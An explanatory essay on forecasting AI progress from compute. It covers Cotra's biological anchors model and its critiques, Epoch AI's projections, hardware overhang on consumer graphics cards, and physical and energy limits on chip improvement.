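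AI may also not need as many operations as a brain. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) compares a ten-year-old's brain, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a frontier model that uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, the model would use a fiftieth as many operations as the brain. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, close to the time a child might need. But this is one game, and the model may need much more computation than a child for other tasks, or be unable to do them.

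### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her report is known as "Bio Anchors" because it estimates the compute needed for training from several biological quantities, or anchors, including some based on the brain.

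The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does roughly 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, or about a billion seconds. An RTX 5090 would take less than half a minute to do one second of the brain's operations and about 500 years to do a lifetime's worth. Other anchors use the size of the brain, the information in the genome or all the computation that animals' brains have done since evolution began. Cotra combined them into a wide range of possible computing requirements.

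She then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to estimate the year when developers' effective compute would pass the requirement. Her median estimate was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years from 2025. This was very close to the measured trend for graphics processors up to 2021, which was 2.46 years, and data-centre buyers have since done somewhat better than that. But her starting estimate was much too low. In 2020 she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and in 2022 she raised this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists her reasons: newer chips were two to three times faster, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers were getting closer to the chips' peak speed.

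Hadshar also ran Cotra's model with estimates that superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave in a 2022 tournament. Their estimates implied that the price of computation would halve only every 4.1 years, and they expected spending to double every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5. These estimates moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090, and the slower growth in spending made the largest difference.

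A simplified version of the model shows the effect of chip prices alone. Suppose spending doubles every 2.5 years, algorithmic efficiency every 3 years (within Cotra's range of 2 to 3.5) and computation per dollar every 2.5 years. Effective compute then doubles

1/2.5 + 1/3 + 1/2.5 = 1.13 times a year,

or 28.3 times between 2025 and 2050. Take that as the requirement and change only the rate for chips:

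| Computation per dollar doubles every | Date if spending keeps growing | Date if spending levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years (data-centre chips, 2023 to 2025) | 2046 | 2046 |
| 2.5 years (Cotra) | 2050 | 2050 |
| 4.1 years (superforecasters) | 2054 | 2056 |
| Never | 2064 | 2077 |

The last column follows Cotra's assumption that a training run can't cost more than about 1 percent of a large country's GDP. In this version, spending reaches that limit around 2047 and then grows by only 3 percent a year, so chips matter more from then on. The requirement is adjusted so that her rate still gives 2050.

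Algorithms have a much larger effect. If their efficiency triples every year, as several studies estimate, and Cotra's other rates stay the same, her forecast moves from 2050 to 2037. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, identifies her estimate of algorithmic progress as her main error. She expected an improvement of about 30 percent a year, but the measured rate was about 200 percent. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. John Crox put updated figures into Tom Davidson's successor to her model and got 2030.

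Astral Codex Ten takes that result as a sign that the method was sound. But the result agrees only with what many people now expect, and nobody will know whether 2030 is right until then. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* objects that estimating the compute requirement is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the milder criticism that she should also have allowed for uncertainty in the growth rates, which would have made her range of dates much wider.

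In 2023, Epoch AI dropped the biology but otherwise used the same method, estimating the requirement from how quickly language models improve with more computation. To meet the requirement, a model had to write about science well enough that an expert would need to read a long stretch before being able to tell its writing from a person's. The forecast, in which home computers play no part, gave a median date of 2029, with an 80 percent range of 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI presented it as an extrapolation of trends and not as its overall view.

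### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when there is already enough hardware for some ability but nobody has written the software. When the software appears, AI improves suddenly because nobody has to wait for more chips. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed is right, top gaming cards are as fast as a brain but don't run anything as capable as a person, so there may be an overhang now.

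A fixed card makes a good test because any improvement in what it can run must come from software. The RTX 2080 Ti of 2018, which has 11 GB of memory, can run DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model of May 2025, which does well on hard science questions. In this sense there was a large overhang in 2018, because the card was capable of far more than anyone used it for.

There was no such overhang in training. Alibaba trained the original version of that model on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Cotra estimated that AlphaStar, a game-playing system from 2019 and one of the largest training runs of its time, took 1.3 × 10²³. Even with today's methods, a developer in 2018 would have needed a training run more than ten times as large as AlphaStar's to fill that gaming card with a good model.

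The improvement was also fairly gradual. The best GPQA-Diamond score on an RTX 4090 rose from 36 percent in June 2024 to about 59 percent in January 2025 and 69 percent that August. The January jump comes closest to a sudden release of unused capacity, but it came from distilling DeepSeek's R1, a larger model that needed data-centre chips to train and run.

Abilities can still spread suddenly. Perhaps 80 million gaming PCs have cards with 8 or 12 GB of memory, and most could run DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model the day it came out. If someone published a small model with a dangerous ability, many people would already own the hardware to run it.

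### Physical limits on chips

All these forecasts assume that chips keep improving. Moravec noted that engineers had predicted an end to progress in the mid-1970s and again in 1996, and he correctly expected them to find ways around the obstacles. Kurzweil thought Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but the circuits that do the arithmetic are still mostly flat.

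Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) estimated when graphics processors would stop getting faster. It used data on 1,948 models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the gains in speed. It assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. In the median projection, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and designers can't fit more cores after 2033. The paper projected that progress would end between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second, not counting tensor cores.

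The RTX 5090 has already reached the bottom of that range. The top gaming card would reach the upper end around 2033 if progress continued at the pace seen from the GTX 580 to the RTX 5090.

The exact dates are doubtful because the projection measures transistors by the names of manufacturing processes, and a "1 nanometre" process won't have parts that small. The projection also leaves out three-dimensional designs. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021) argues against an early end, and Epoch AI cites the paper's estimate that manufacturers could still fit 20 to 100 times as many transistors into a given area, depending on how well they can stack chips.

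Energy sets a separate limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, studied the kind of circuit that nearly all processors use. They added the energy that transistors use to switch to the energy needed to send signals along the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here C is the wire's capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length, N is the number of wires carrying a signal and V is the voltage. All these quantities are uncertain, so Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from plausible ranges. They concluded that efficiency could improve 50- to 1,000-fold. Their middle estimate at 16 bits was about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, a chip from 2022.

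A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings. If efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, as it has for Nvidia's best data-centre chips, it would reach this limit around 2034, though that rate includes the one-off switch to 16-bit numbers. At the slower rate of gaming cards, about three years per doubling, it would reach the limit more than 20 years after the H100. Electricity alone would not constrain AI training for a long time. With chips at the middle estimate, a year of the world's energy use could power a training run billions of times larger than GPT-4's.

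### If chips stopped improving

If consumer hardware alone stopped improving, forecasts of the most capable AI would hardly change, because frontier developers don't train on gaming cards and Nvidia no longer needs gamers' money to develop its accelerators.

Home users would fall behind slowly, because larger cards accounted for only 12 to 20 percent of the recent improvement in home models. If home models have been keeping pace with the frontier, losing that contribution would lengthen their lag by about two months a year. A ten-month lag would grow to between 17 and 22 months after five years.

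A stall in data-centre chips would matter more. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, effective compute would grow tenfold a year instead of 15-fold, so reaching any given level would take about 17 percent longer. A milestone due in four years would arrive about eight months late.

The delay would be longer if spending had also stopped growing. Chips and algorithms would then be the only sources of growth, and losing chips as a source would make each milestone take 36 percent longer. The delay would be longer still if some algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

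These figures assume that developers can use more chips instead of faster ones. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* considers developers who are short of time rather than money, for whom the speed of each chip matters. Because of limits on batch size and communication, a company can't always finish a training run sooner by adding chips. It would also have to find more electricity to run them, since chips would no longer be getting more efficient.

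The cause of a stall in gaming cards matters to a forecaster. If Nvidia is giving memory and factory space to accelerators, as it seems to be doing now, gaming cards can improve slowly while data centres grow rapidly. If transistors have stopped shrinking, progress in both kinds of chip will slow.
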